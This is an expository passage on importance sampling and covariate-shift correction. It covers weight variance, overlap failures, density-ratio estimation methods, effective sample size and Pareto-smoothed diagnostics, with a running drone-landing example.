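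Estimating the probability that a standard normal variable Z exceeds 3 shows how much importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed. The true value is μ = 0.00135, so only about one direct draw in 740 is above 3. In direct sampling, f is 1 for a draw above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the variance per sample is μ(1 − μ) = 0.001348.

Now take as the proposal a normal distribution centred at 3, also with variance 1. Half its draws are above 3. The weight is the ratio of the two densities:

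w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 3)²/2) = exp(9/2 − 3x)

The variance formula needs the target average of w(x)f(x)². Writing φ for the standard normal density and completing the square gives

∫ from 3 to ∞ of exp(9/2 − 3x) φ(x) dx = e⁹ ∫ from 3 to ∞ of φ(x + 3) dx = e⁹ P(Z > 6)

The second moment is 8,103 × 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 7.99 × 10⁻⁶. Subtracting μ², which is 1.82 × 10⁻⁶, leaves a variance of 6.17 × 10⁻⁶ per sample, about 218 times smaller than the 0.001348 for direct sampling. To get a standard error of 10% of the true value, direct sampling needs about 74,000 draws and the shifted proposal about 340.

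The gain is specific to this f and this estimator. Using the same draws to estimate the mean of the standard normal would give a variance per sample of 10e⁹, about 81,000 times that of direct sampling. Draws below 3 can have very large weights, which are multiplied by zero in the tail calculation but not in the calculation of the mean. These weights also enter the denominator of the self-normalised estimator, whose approximate variance for the tail probability is 11 times that of direct sampling. The plain estimator is therefore usually the better choice for rare events with known densities.

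Finding a good proposal takes some understanding of the problem. Owen describes a software project of ten tasks with random durations and asks how likely it is to take more than 70 days. Direct simulation produced two such cases in 10,000. When he made every task four times as long on average, a single simulation had 43% of the total weight, and the effective sample size (a rough count of the samples that contribute) was about 4.9. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 simulations, he estimated the probability at 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about a sixth of the direct estimate, with a variance about 1,200 times lower than that of direct simulation.

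### When the source has thin tails

A source can satisfy the overlap condition everywhere and still be useless. Suppose that source and target are both normal with mean zero, and that the target's variance is r times the source's. The average squared weight is the integral of p_t(x)²/p_s(x). If the source variance is 1, the integrand is proportional to

exp(−x² (1/r − 1/2))

When r is below 2, the integrand shrinks as x moves away from zero and the integral is finite. The variance of the weights is then 1/√(r(2 − r)) − 1. The integrand is constant when r = 2 and grows when r is above 2, so the integral is infinite in both cases.

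| Target variance ÷ source variance | Variance of the weights |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 1.99 | 6.1 |
| 2 or more | infinite |

By this measure, a source with a hundred times the target's variance is no worse than one with just over half the target's variance. Llorente and Martino write that a source that is too wide is generally not catastrophic, but one that is too narrow can be. Someone choosing a proposal can make it wide, or cap the weights by mixing in some draws from the target itself (a defensive mixture).

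The engineer cannot change the spread of speeds in her log. If the standard deviation of the drone's sideways speed was 1 metre per second in the log and will be 1.5 in next month's winds, r is 2.25 and the weights have infinite variance. A speed of 4 metres per second has a weight of 57, but the old conditions produce a speed that extreme only about once in 16,000 readings. A speed of 5 metres per second has a weight of about 690, but speeds that extreme occur less than once in a million readings. Until one appears in the log, the estimate omits most of the extreme speeds' contribution to the average.

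Infinite variance invalidates the usual standard error, although the plain estimator remains unbiased and consistent. The engineer may not notice the problem, because the weights in any finite log have a finite sample variance. Kennedy warns against relying on a large variance estimate to reveal that a few weights dominate, because the estimate depends on the same weights and may be inaccurate in that case.

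Small mismatches also multiply across dimensions. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, also titled *Monte Carlo methods*, show that the variance of the weights grows exponentially with the number of independent inputs. If the source's standard deviation is 1.2 times the target's, the variance is 0.05 for one input and about 133 for a hundred. (The slides give 18,000 for a hundred inputs, apparently because of a missing square root.)

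### When part of the target is missing

If the source distribution has zero density on part of the target's support, the second line of the proof is false. The plain estimator then converges to the integral of f(x)p_t(x) over S alone, as if f were zero everywhere else.

In the earlier plan, a fifth of next month's landings will be at two metres per second, a speed absent from the log, and the rest will split evenly between the two recorded speeds. The weights for the recorded speeds are now 0.44 and 4. With more data, the plain estimate approaches 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.6 newtons, which would be right only if the air did not push at all on the fastest landings. The self-normalised estimate approaches 1.6/0.8 = 2 newtons, which would be right only if the force on those landings equalled the average force on the others. Both are below the range of 2.6 to 3.2 newtons that followed from the assumption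 about steepness.

The calculation gives no error message. It evaluates weights only at recorded speeds, so it never divides by zero, and the weights are moderate. The only sign of the problem is that the weights average 0.8 instead of 1. The engineer can see this sign only if she knows both densities in full, and rescaling the weights to average 1 removes the sign.

The same failure can occur even when overlap holds in theory. Owen estimated the probability that the larger of two independent standard normal variables exceeds 6. Either variable can exceed 6, so there are two separate regions to sample. He used a popular adaptive method that moves the proposal toward the important samples found so far, with ten rounds of 1,000 draws. The proposal settled on one region, so the estimate was about half the true probability.

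Thomas and Brunskill's estimator deals with the opposite mismatch, in which the source covers inputs that the target never produces. In their simplest example, the source is uniform on [0, 2], the target is uniform on [0, 1], and f equals 1 throughout the target's range. Every sample in that range has a weight of 2. If six samples out of ten fall there, the plain estimate is 1.2, and if four do, it is 0.8, even though f equals 1 for every relevant sample.

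They remove this error by discarding the samples outside the target's support. If k samples remain, and c is the known probability that a source sample falls inside, their estimate is

(c/k) Σ w(x_i) f(x_i)

The plain estimator is the same formula with the observed fraction k/n in place of c, so its extra variance comes from estimating c, which the user already knows. In the example, the new estimate is exactly 1 whenever k is at least 1. In a harder case, the target was uniform on [0, 0.5], f took the values 9 and 11, and there were 50 samples. The new estimator's mean squared error was 0.086, against 6.08 for the plain estimator. The plain estimator can still do slightly better when μ is close to zero.

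Thomas and Brunskill also tested the method on a simulated diabetes patient, using 30 days of data from one range of insulin settings to predict the results of a narrower range. Their estimator had a much lower error than the plain one when the new range was small, and about the same error as the self-normalised estimator. Unlike the self-normalised estimator, theirs is unbiased provided at least one sample falls inside the target's support, so they could use a standard inequality to calculate confidence limits for the estimate. These limits were tighter than the plain estimator's at every sample size they tried.

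The method requires the user to know c, and the region it keeps must lie inside the source's support. The method would help the engineer if her log contained many landings at speeds that nobody will use again, but it can't help with landings at two metres per second because the log has no records of them.

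## Checking overlap and estimating the weights

The calculations so far assumed that the engineer knew the densities. In practice, she has to estimate the weights from two lists of inputs, one from her log and one from the conditions she expects next month. She should first check that only the distribution of inputs has changed and that the log covers the target.

### Have only the inputs changed?

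The ratio p_t(x)/p_s(x) corrects only for a change in the inputs. As the pneumonia example showed, we can't tell from target inputs alone whether p(y|x) has changed too. Lu and colleagues therefore consider target data with outputs essential when the kind of shift is unknown.

With even a few new measurements, the engineer can detect a large change, but she will usually miss a small one. Suppose she knows from a long log that the air pushes with an average of 3 newtons at one metre per second, and that single readings have a standard deviation of 4 newtons. The average of 16 new readings at that speed has a standard error of 1 newton. With a test at the usual 5% significance level, she would almost always detect a rise to 7 newtons but would miss a rise to 4 newtons about five times in six.

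She also has to check whether x includes everything that affects the force. If next month is windier and the log does not record wind, the average force at the same height and speed will change. The covariate shift assumption then fails, even though the physics is the same.

### Telling source from target

A simple way to compare two lists of inputs is to train a domain classifier, which predicts which list an input came from. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes how to use one as a test. One labels the source inputs 0 and the target inputs 1, shuffles them, trains on one part and measures accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are identical and the lists equally long, the accuracy should be close to 50%. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives the variance of the accuracy in that case as about 1/(4n) for n test inputs. With 400 test inputs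 the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 56% is fair evidence of a difference. With 40,000 test inputs, 51% would be very strong evidence of a difference, but the difference may be too small to matter.

For weighting, the size of the accuracy matters more than its statistical significance. With lists of equal length, the best accuracy that any classifier can reach is

1 − ½ ∫ min(p_s(x), p_t(x)) dx

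The integral is the area that the two density curves share, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. Sampling error aside, a classifier accuracy of 99% means the curves share at most 2% of their area. Nearly all the source samples then have weights close to zero, so any weighted average depends on the few that remain. A low accuracy is less informative, because a poor classifier can miss a real difference.

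Raw accuracy is misleading when the lists differ in length. With 1,000 source inputs and 500 target inputs, a classifier that always predicts "source" is right two thirds of the time. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) recommends moving the cutoff to match the class shares. In this example, the classifier would predict "target" whenever P(target|x) exceeds 1/3. The engineer can then average the accuracies on the two lists.

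Average accuracy alone can also fail to reveal a gap in the log's coverage. In the landing example, where the log splits 90 to 10 between two speeds and future landings will split evenly, the best average accuracy is 70%. If a fifth of future landings will instead be at two metres per second, with the rest still split evenly between the original speeds, the best average accuracy is 75%. That is only slightly higher, even though the log has no landings at the new speed. The engineer should therefore also look at the individual target inputs that the classifier assigns to the target with near certainty, which here would be the landings at two metres per second.

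Near-perfect accuracy can also be a false alarm. If the log is from July and the target inputs are from October, a classifier that receives the date will separate them perfectly, although the date itself has no effect on the air. The engineer can remove the date and repeat the test, but removing an input is safe only if it adds no information about the output once the other inputs are known.

### From the classifier to the weights

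The same classifier supplies the weights. Suppose the engineer pools n_s source inputs and n_t target inputs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input with value x came from the target list is

P(target|x) = n_t p_t(x) / [n_s p_s(x) + n_t p_t(x)]

P(source|x) has the same denominator, with n_s p_s(x) on top. Dividing one by the other gives (n_t/n_s) × p_t(x)/p_s(x), so

w(x) = (n_s/n_t) × P(target|x) / P(source|x)

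With 1,000 source samples, 500 target samples and P(target|x) = 0.6, the weight is 2 × 0.6/0.4 = 3. If the engineer forgot the factor of 2, she would get 1.5. That would halve the plain estimate but leave the self-normalised one unchanged. The cutoff of 1/3 used above is the probability at which the weight equals 1.

A classifier can classify almost every sample correctly and still give poor weights, because the weights depend on its exact probabilities. In this example, raising P(target|x) from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the weight from 2 to 2.08, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the weight from 98 to 198.

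### Estimating the ratio directly

One could also estimate the two densities separately and divide, but a small error in a small denominator can cause a large error in the weight. If the source density at some input is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.002, the weight is five times too large. Three older methods avoid this by estimating the ratio directly, as the domain classifier does.

**Kernel mean matching** chooses a weight for each source sample so that the weighted source resembles the target. It minimises

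‖ (1/n_t) Σ_j K(x_j, ·) − (1/n_s) Σ_i w_i K(x_i, ·) ‖²

where j runs over the target inputs, i runs over the source inputs, and the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. Matching only the mean of x would leave many possible sets of weights. Kimura and Hino point out that no finite number of moments is sure to pin down the true ratio, whereas a Gaussian kernel matches all of them. The practical version that Lu and colleagues describe also caps each weight and keeps the average weight close to 1. In its favour, the method assumes no particular shape for w(x), and it reduces to a standard quadratic optimisation problem. But it gives weights only for the samples in hand, not a function that the engineer could apply to a new record.

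**KLIEP** (the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure) fits a function w(x) by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p_t(x) to w(x)p_s(x):

∫ p_t(x) log [p_t(x) / (w(x)p_s(x))] dx

Only the term −∫ p_t(x) log w(x) dx depends on w. Given samples, KLIEP therefore maximises the average of log w(x) over the target inputs, while keeping w(x) non-negative and its average over the source inputs equal to 1. Because this objective is an average over target inputs, the engineer can choose settings such as the kernel width by comparing its value on held-out target inputs.

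**Least-squares importance fitting** (LSIF) fits a function g(x) to the ratio by minimising the mean squared difference over the source:

½ E_s[(g(x) − w(x))²] = ½ E_s[g(x)²] − E_t[g(x)] + constant

The middle term follows from the importance sampling identity E_s[w(x)g(x)] = E_t[g(x)]. The unknown ratio appears only in the constant, so the engineer can estimate the other two terms from her lists. LSIF builds g from fixed basis functions, often Gaussians, with non-negative coefficients.

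The unconstrained version, uLSIF, drops the requirement that the coefficients be non-negative and adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of their squares. The solution is then (H + λI)⁻¹h, where H contains the source averages of products of basis functions and h contains their target averages. The method then sets any negative coefficients to zero. Each fit is fast because it requires solving only one set of linear equations.

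With one basis function for each of the two recorded speeds and no penalty, all three methods recover the weights of 0.56 and 5 in the landing example. A uLSIF penalty of λ = 0.1 reduces them to 0.5 and 2.5. The larger weight falls by a larger proportion because only a tenth of the source data are at the higher speed. With the reduced weights, the self-normalised estimate of the mean force is 1.7 newtons instead of 2.

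The methods also differ when the log lacks part of the target. If a fifth of the target landings are at two metres per second and the log has none at that speed, LSIF and an accurate domain classifier give the same weights as before, 0.44 and 4. Their average over the log is 0.8, which shows that a fifth of the target is missing. KLIEP and kernel mean matching hold the average at or near 1, so they return about 0.56 and 5, the same weights as for a target without those landings.

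### Bounded and unbounded ratios

The true ratio may have no upper limit even where source and target overlap. If the source is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target has the density −log x, the ratio grows without limit as x approaches 0. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* and point out that standard kernel methods can't represent such a ratio because they search only among bounded functions.

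The relative density ratio avoids the problem by mixing some of the target into the denominator:

φ(x) = p_t(x) / [(1 − α)p_s(x) + αp_t(x)] = w(x) / [αw(x) + 1 − α]

Here α is chosen by the user between 0 and 1, and φ(x) can never exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1, the weight of 690 for a sideways speed of 5 metres per second in the drone example becomes 9.9. Using φ as the weight biases the estimates. In the landing example, the correct value is 2 newtons and the unweighted average is 1.2, while self-normalised estimates that use φ approach 1.81 when α = 0.1 and 1.41 when α = 0.5.

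Liu, Fan and colleagues use φ only as an intermediate step. They estimate it with a kernel method, truncate it, and convert it back with

w(x) = (1 − α)φ(x) / [1 − αφ(x)]

The truncation keeps the denominator away from zero, and the resulting limit on the weights rises as the number of inputs grows.

Their convergence guarantee requires φ to be smooth and the average of w(x)^m over the source to be finite for some m above 2. With n unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the error bound is proportional to n^(−a), where

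a = [ι/(2ι + 1)] × (1 − 4/m)

and ι, which is at least 1/2, measures the smoothness of φ. Although the theorem allows any m above 2, the bound shrinks only if m is above 4. For normal distributions centred on the same point, an average that stays finite above the fourth power requires the target's variance to be less than 4/3 of the source's. In the drone's windy month it was 2.25 times as large. When ι = 1, halving the bound takes 8 times as many inputs if every power of the weights has a finite average, and 64 times as many if m = 8.

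Liu, Fan and colleagues also calculate how many unlabelled inputs a weighted regression needs to do nearly as well as it would with the true ratio. Again with ι = 1 and every power finite, this number must grow as the number of labelled examples to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, with 1,000 labelled examples that is about 32,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution. Regularisation, truncation and the conversion back to w(x) all introduce bias, and the paper leaves removing this bias to future work.

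### Why many inputs make the ratio hard to estimate

Small shifts in many inputs greatly increase the variance of the weights, even when most of those inputs have nothing to do with the output. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, analyse a case in which every input is uniform between 0 and 1 in the source, and only one of them affects the output. In the target, input j has the density 1 + τ_j(2x_j − 1). If τ_j is 0.5, the mean of that input moves only from 0.50 to 0.58, but each such input multiplies the average squared weight by 1 + τ_j²/3, or about 1.083, and fifty of them multiply it by about 55. The leading term in the error of a predictor trained with the full weights grows by the same factor, so the engineer would need about 55 times as much labelled data to make up for fifty inputs that she could have left out.

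Many small shifts also add up to a large separation between source and target, which makes the ratio itself nearly impossible to learn. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, measure this separation in nats using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of log w(x) over the target. They found that estimates from a classifier are often severely inaccurate above about 20 nats. Forty independent normal inputs reach that level if each shifts by one standard deviation.

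Rhodes and colleagues trace the problem to the finite sample. In one test, they used two normal distributions with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and one millionth. The classifier had a single parameter and could represent the true ratio exactly. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was still far from the truth, because almost any value of the parameter separated the samples nearly perfectly. The divergence here is only about 13 nats, so 20 nats is not a safe limit. Over the range they plotted, an exponential increase in the sample size reduced the error only linearly.

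*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) describes a similar failure in logistic regression. Suppose the source and target are normal distributions with variance 1, centred at −4 and 4. The logarithm of the target-to-source ratio is 8x, a straight line that logistic regression can represent. But 1,000 samples from each distribution will almost always fall into two separate groups, and making the line steeper then always improves the regression's score. As the line steepens, the estimated ratio approaches zero at every source sample and infinity at every target sample.

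As a remedy, Rhodes and colleagues propose creating a chain of intermediate datasets between source and target, for example by mixing pairs of samples in gradually changing proportions. They train a classifier on each neighbouring pair of datasets and multiply the resulting ratios. In the test with the two normal distributions, this gave an almost exact estimate from the same 10,000 samples.

*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) objects that the remedy introduces another distribution shift. Each classifier learns from one pair of intermediate datasets, but the user then applies it to inputs from the original distributions. The paper reports that this mismatch can greatly reduce accuracy, and proposes a multinomial classifier (one that chooses among more than two classes) to avoid it. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed the mismatch but found that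 it did no harm in their own experiments, and suggested that this might be because the classifiers shared parameters.

An accurate ratio is not enough to correct an average. At a separation of 20 nats, the logarithm of the weight averages 20 over the target, which corresponds to a weight of about 485 million. Because weights average 1 over the source, at most one source sample in 485 million can have a weight that large. The engineer's log would contain no such samples, so even the exact ratio would not help her.

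### Weights from learned features

If most inputs are irrelevant, the engineer can try computing the weights from a few relevant features instead. A trained neural network produces such features in its hidden layers.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, pointed out that estimating weights for a deep network is circular, because good weights require features from a well-trained network and training the network well requires good weights. Training the network without weights first biases its features toward the source data. Their method, dynamic importance weighting, alternates between estimating weights and training the network. For each small batch of data, it computes features with the current network, finds weights by kernel mean matching, and updates the network with those weights.

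They proved that features preserve the true ratio if the mapping from data to features is fixed, deterministic and invertible, but in practice they could not check that the mapping was invertible. The version they recommend uses only one number per example, the network's current loss, to find weights that make the source losses resemble the target losses. It is not designed to recover the true ratio.

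Fang and colleagues tested this with wrong training labels and with label shift, but not with covariate shift. The method used a small set of correctly labeled target examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they changed 40% of the training labels at random. Kernel mean matching on the raw data gave 44.3% accuracy. Matching losses from a network pretrained without importance weights gave 76.4%, and the dynamic version gave 80.4%.

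The gains in accuracy under label shift were much smaller. When common classes in a set of clothing images had 100 times as many examples as rare ones, the average error of the weights was 0.45, compared with 1.10 for kernel mean matching on the raw data. But accuracy was 84.0% with these weights, 83.5% with no weights and 83.3% with the true weights, and all three figures varied by more than a percentage point between runs. An engineer who has only a list of planned states could not use the recommended version, because it needs the outputs to compute a loss.

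Jiao and colleagues' method needs no target outputs. Using separate data for each stage, it first learns a short list of features from labelled source data, then trains a domain classifier on those features to get the weights, and finally trains a weighted predictor. The features may be distributed differently in the source and target, since the weights correct for that.

If the features keep everything in x that helps predict y, the weight for a set of features is the average of the original weights over the source inputs that share those features. Averaging removes variation from irrelevant parts of x, so the variance of the weighted loss cannot increase.

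The method also learns the ratio in fewer dimensions. For functions of smoothness β, Jiao and colleagues' bound on the predictor's excess loss shrinks roughly as n^(−β/(2β + k)), where k is the number of inputs to the weights. With β = 2, halving the bound would take about 4.5 quadrillion times as much data for 100 raw inputs, but about 23 times as much for five learned features. This comparison assumes that the functions are equally smooth in both cases, that the learned features lose nothing useful, and that the true ratio lies between two positive constants, which rules out the unbounded ratios that Liu, Fan and colleagues study.

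The experimental results are mixed. Jiao and colleagues compared their method with three variants on six datasets and had the highest average accuracy on all six:

| Dataset | Weights from features | Features, weights from raw inputs | Features, no weights | Raw inputs, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons (simulated) | 91.1% | 81.6% | 84.8% | 71.7% |
| Circles (simulated) | 97.0% | 96.4% | 95.2% | 95.7% |
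| Office-Caltech (photographs) | 68.9% | 67.2% | 66.7% | 37.0% |

On the two-moons data, weights estimated from the raw inputs did worse than no weights. On the photographs, most of the gain came from the features, and the weights added only about two percentage points.

When Jiao and colleagues started from a network pretrained on a large image collection, their method did worse than all ten alternatives on three of the four target sets of photographs. On one of these three, it reached 85.9%, while ordinary training without correction reached 95.8%. The experiments also depart from the theory. Jiao and colleagues damped the weights to reduce variance, and they say the differences between the sets of photographs do not establish covariate shift.

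### When the features leave out something that matters

Suppose that at one metre per second the air pushes with 4 newtons close to the ground and 2 newtons higher up. In the log, 80% of the readings at that speed come from higher up, but in the target only 20% will. If the engineer's features include speed but not height, the log gives an average of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 newtons at that speed, while the target average is 3.6 newtons.

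Weights based on speed alone cannot correct this. If the speeds have the same distribution in both lists, every weight is 1, and the output of a domain classifier trained only on speed will indicate perfect overlap. Force still depends on height and speed in the same way, but the engineer has discarded height, and the relation between speed and force alone differs between the lists. This turns a covariate shift into a change in the relation between x and y.

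Jiao and colleagues' general error bound has one term for this mismatch and another for the accuracy that even the best predictor loses when its features are missing information. Weights computed from all the original inputs remove the mismatch, whatever features the predictor uses. In the example, these weights are 0.25 for the higher readings and 4 for the lower ones, which gives the correct 3.6 newtons. But a predictor given only speed still could not distinguish the 2-newton cases from the 4-newton ones.

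The engineer can check her log for this problem before she discards an input. If adding height improves predictions of force from speed, she has to keep it. Jiao and colleagues prove that features which lose no predictive information in the source also lose none in the target, provided covariate shift and overlap hold. But if only a few fast landings in the log have readings close to the ground, the test will have little power to show that height matters.

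## Judging the weights and limiting their variance

Accurate weights do not guarantee an accurate average. If a few landings carry most of the total weight, the average depends mainly on the noise in those landings. The engineer therefore needs to measure how unevenly the weight is spread and know what she gives up by evening it out.

### Effective sample size

The usual measure is the effective sample size:

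ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The effective sample size (ESS) equals n when all n weights are the same, and is close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the rest combined. The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If each reading has independent noise of variance s², the noise gives the self-normalised estimate a variance of s²/ESS, the same as for a plain average of ESS readings. In the landing log, 90 landings have a weight of 0.56 and 10 have a weight of 5. The ESS is 36, so the weighted log of 100 landings is about as informative as 36 landings from the target.

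In a long log, the average weight approaches 1 and the average squared weight approaches E_s[w(x)²]. The usable fraction, ESS/n, therefore approaches

1 / E_s[w(x)²] = exp(−D₂)

where D₂ = log E_s[w(x)²] is the Rényi divergence of order 2, a measure of how far the target lies from the source. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove this limit for weights with a finite second moment.

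Suppose the source and target are normal distributions with variance 1 whose means differ by m. The weight is then exp(mx − m²/2), and

E_s[w(x)²] = exp(−m²) × E_s[exp(2mx)] = exp(−m²) × exp(2m²) = exp(m²)

The usable fraction is exp(−m²), which is 37% for m = 1, 1.8% for m = 2 and 0.012% for m = 3. A log of 10,000 readings would be worth about 3,700, 180 and 1.

With several independent inputs the second moments multiply, so the exponents add. A shift of 0.5 in one input leaves 78% of the log usable, but the same shift in each of 20 inputs leaves exp(−20 × 0.25), or 0.7%. Maia Polo and Vicente also prove that adding an input never raises the usable fraction. In simulations for Maia Polo's master's thesis, *Covariate Shift Adaptation and Dataset Shift Decomposition in Machine Learning* (2021), decision trees trained on shifted normal data got worse as this fraction fell.

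ESS depends only on the weights, so it can be a misleading measure of how well a particular average is estimated. In the earlier tail calculation, the proposal centred at 3 had a usable fraction of 0.012%, yet it needed far fewer draws than direct sampling because f was zero wherever the weights were huge.

### What the second moment guarantees

The second moment also limits how far a model's weighted training error can stray from its true error on the target. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, prove several such limits, assuming that the weights are known exactly and the loss lies between 0 and 1. If no weight exceeds M, then for one fixed predictor, with probability at least 1 − δ,

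target error ≤ weighted training error + 2M log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 E_s[w(x)²] log(1/δ)/n)

For the landing weights, the largest weight M is 5 and the second moment is 2.78. At 95% confidence, the two added terms are 0.10 and 0.41 with 100 landings, and 0.001 and 0.041 with 10,000. The term containing M soon becomes much smaller than the other because it shrinks as 1/n rather than 1/√n. To choose among a finite set of predictors, one adds the logarithm of their number to log(1/δ).

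Cortes and colleagues also show that the dependence on the second moment cannot be avoided in general. If the class contains a predictor that is always wrong and n is large enough, there is a fixed positive probability that the largest gap between weighted training error and target error, over all predictors in the class, is at least √((E_s[w(x)²] − 1)/(4n)).

For most continuous distributions, the weight has no maximum. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two normal distributions with the same variance and means only 0.05 apart. The weight is unbounded, so the bound above does not apply to them. But the weight exceeds 10 only beyond 46 standard deviations from the centre, and its second moment is 1.0025.

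For such cases Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that needs only a finite second moment. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class satisfies

target error ≤ weighted training error + 2^(5/4) √(E_s[w(x)²]) × [(p log(2en/p) + log(4/δ))/n]^(3/8)

where p, the pseudo-dimension, measures how flexible the class is. Ignoring logarithms, halving the added term takes about 6.3 times as much data, compared with 4 times for a term that shrinks as 1/√n. As Maia Polo and Vicente point out, the factor √(E_s[w(x)²]) is one over the square root of the usable fraction. For normals two standard deviations apart it is 7.4, and offsetting it would take about 200 times as much data.

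Cortes and colleagues built a two-dimensional example to show what happens when the second moment of the weights is infinite. The source is an even mixture of two normal distributions centred at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the target is a mixture centred at (0, 0) and (0, 2). Points inside the unit circle are positive and all others are negative. The learner picks the tangent to the circle that has the lowest weighted error. The second moment is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than 1/√2, or about 0.71, times the target's. At 0.75 times, learning succeeded fairly quickly. At 0.3 times, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points, and it varied greatly between runs.

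More data may not reduce the effect of extreme weights. Cortes and colleagues calculate that if the source and target distributions have the same centre and the target's standard deviation is ten times the source's, the largest weight among n samples grows roughly as n^0.99. A few extreme points therefore strongly influence which predictor the learner chooses, however large the sample.

### When a smaller sample is enough

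An estimate can be good even when the usable fraction is tiny. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that importance sampling often needs about exp(L) samples, where L is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log w(x) over the target.

The reasoning is the same as for the separation of 20 nats in the previous section: target draws typically have weights near exp(L), which at most one source sample in exp(L) can reach. With n = exp(L + t) samples, the mean absolute error of the plain estimator is at most

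√(E_t[f(x)²]) × [exp(−t/4) + 2√(P_t(log w(x) > L + t/2))]

Conversely, with exp(L − t) samples, the plain estimate of the constant function 1 will probably fall well below 1. Both results are informative only if log w(x) is usually close to L under the target.

For normals whose means differ by m, L is m²/2, half of D₂. When m = 3, the threshold is about 90 samples, whereas 8,103 source samples are worth only one target sample if judged by 1/E_s[w(x)²]. The second moment comes mostly from inputs around 6, whereas the target's inputs lie mostly around 3 and rarely reach 6, so the inputs that add most to the variance hardly ever affect an actual estimate. The threshold of 90 is itself rough, because the standard deviation of log w(x) is 3, which corresponds to a factor of 20 either way.

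In a similar example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, the source is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is the same count for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL threshold is about 3,700 samples, and the second moment of the weights is about 2.8 million. *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals* (2022) confirms that the sample size based on KL divergence can be arbitrarily more accurate than the one based on variance.

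The contrast is greatest when the second moment of the weights is infinite. This happened in the drone's windy month, when the target's standard deviation was 1.5 times the source's, so the usable fraction tends to zero as the log grows. The KL divergence, however, is only 0.22. Chatterjee and Diaconis's bound limits the mean absolute error to about 24% of the root-mean-square of f with 10,000 readings and 8% with a million. These limits are loose, but the usual variance formula gives no finite limit in this case.

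For a rare event, L must be calculated from the target restricted to that event. For the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 3, the threshold is about 740 draws for direct sampling and between 3 and 4 draws for the proposal centred at 3. These thresholds give only the order of magnitude at which estimates begin to work, and a precise estimate takes many more draws. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) proposes a necessary and sufficient condition to close the remaining gap between Chatterjee and Diaconis's upper and lower results.

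### When the log has missed what matters

The engineer can rarely calculate L or E_s[w(x)²], because both require the true densities. She has to estimate them from her log, which may lack the inputs that would reveal a problem.

In the coin example, Chatterjee and Diaconis took up to a million samples and tracked the estimated standard deviation of the result. This standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, even while the actual error showed that the estimate had not converged. They suspect that self-normalised diagnostics, including ESS, have the same weakness, but have not proved it.

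A simpler example of theirs shows how ESS can fail. Suppose the source picks one of 100 conditions with equal probability. Under the target, 99 of the conditions have probability 0.5% each and the last has 50.5%. The weights are 0.5 for the 99 and 50.5 for the last, and the true usable fraction is 3.9%. A log of 20 readings has an 82% chance of containing none from the last condition. All 20 weights are then equal, so the ESS is 20, its maximum, even though the missing condition makes up half the target. As with the missing landings at two metres per second, the only warning is the average weight, which is 0.5 here instead of the expected 1.

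Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a different diagnostic, the expected share of the total weight that belongs to the largest weight. They would trust the estimate only when this share falls below a threshold such as 1%. The diagnostic detected the failure in the coin example, but they point out that it too can miss a problem like the one with 100 conditions. Calculating the expected share also requires many simulated samples, and the engineer has only one log.

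*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights, 300 of them in a log of 10,000. Its shape parameter k describes how slowly the upper tail decays. For positive k, the weights have finite moments only up to about order 1/k, so their variance is infinite when k exceeds 1/2. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) shows that k is the smallest value such that the Rényi divergence of order 1/k′ is finite for every k′ > k.

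The fitted value, k-hat, is more informative than a yes-or-no test for finite variance. Vehtari and colleagues recommend these readings:

| k-hat | What to expect |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Very stable estimates |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Finite variance, but plain weights become much noisier near 1/2 |
| 1/2 to 0.7 | Infinite variance, but useful estimates if one smooths the weights |
| 0.7 to 1 | Impractically slow convergence and unreliable error estimates |
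| 1 or more | No finite mean, and possibly a large bias |

When the source and target are both normal and the target is wider, k is 1 minus the source variance divided by the target variance. That gives 0.56 for the drone's windy month, so the engineer may still get a useful estimate despite the infinite variance. In Cortes and colleagues' example, k is 0.44 where learning succeeded and 0.91 where it failed. Vehtari and colleagues also suggest calculating k-hat for the weights multiplied by f, because whether a tail is harmful may depend on the average being estimated.

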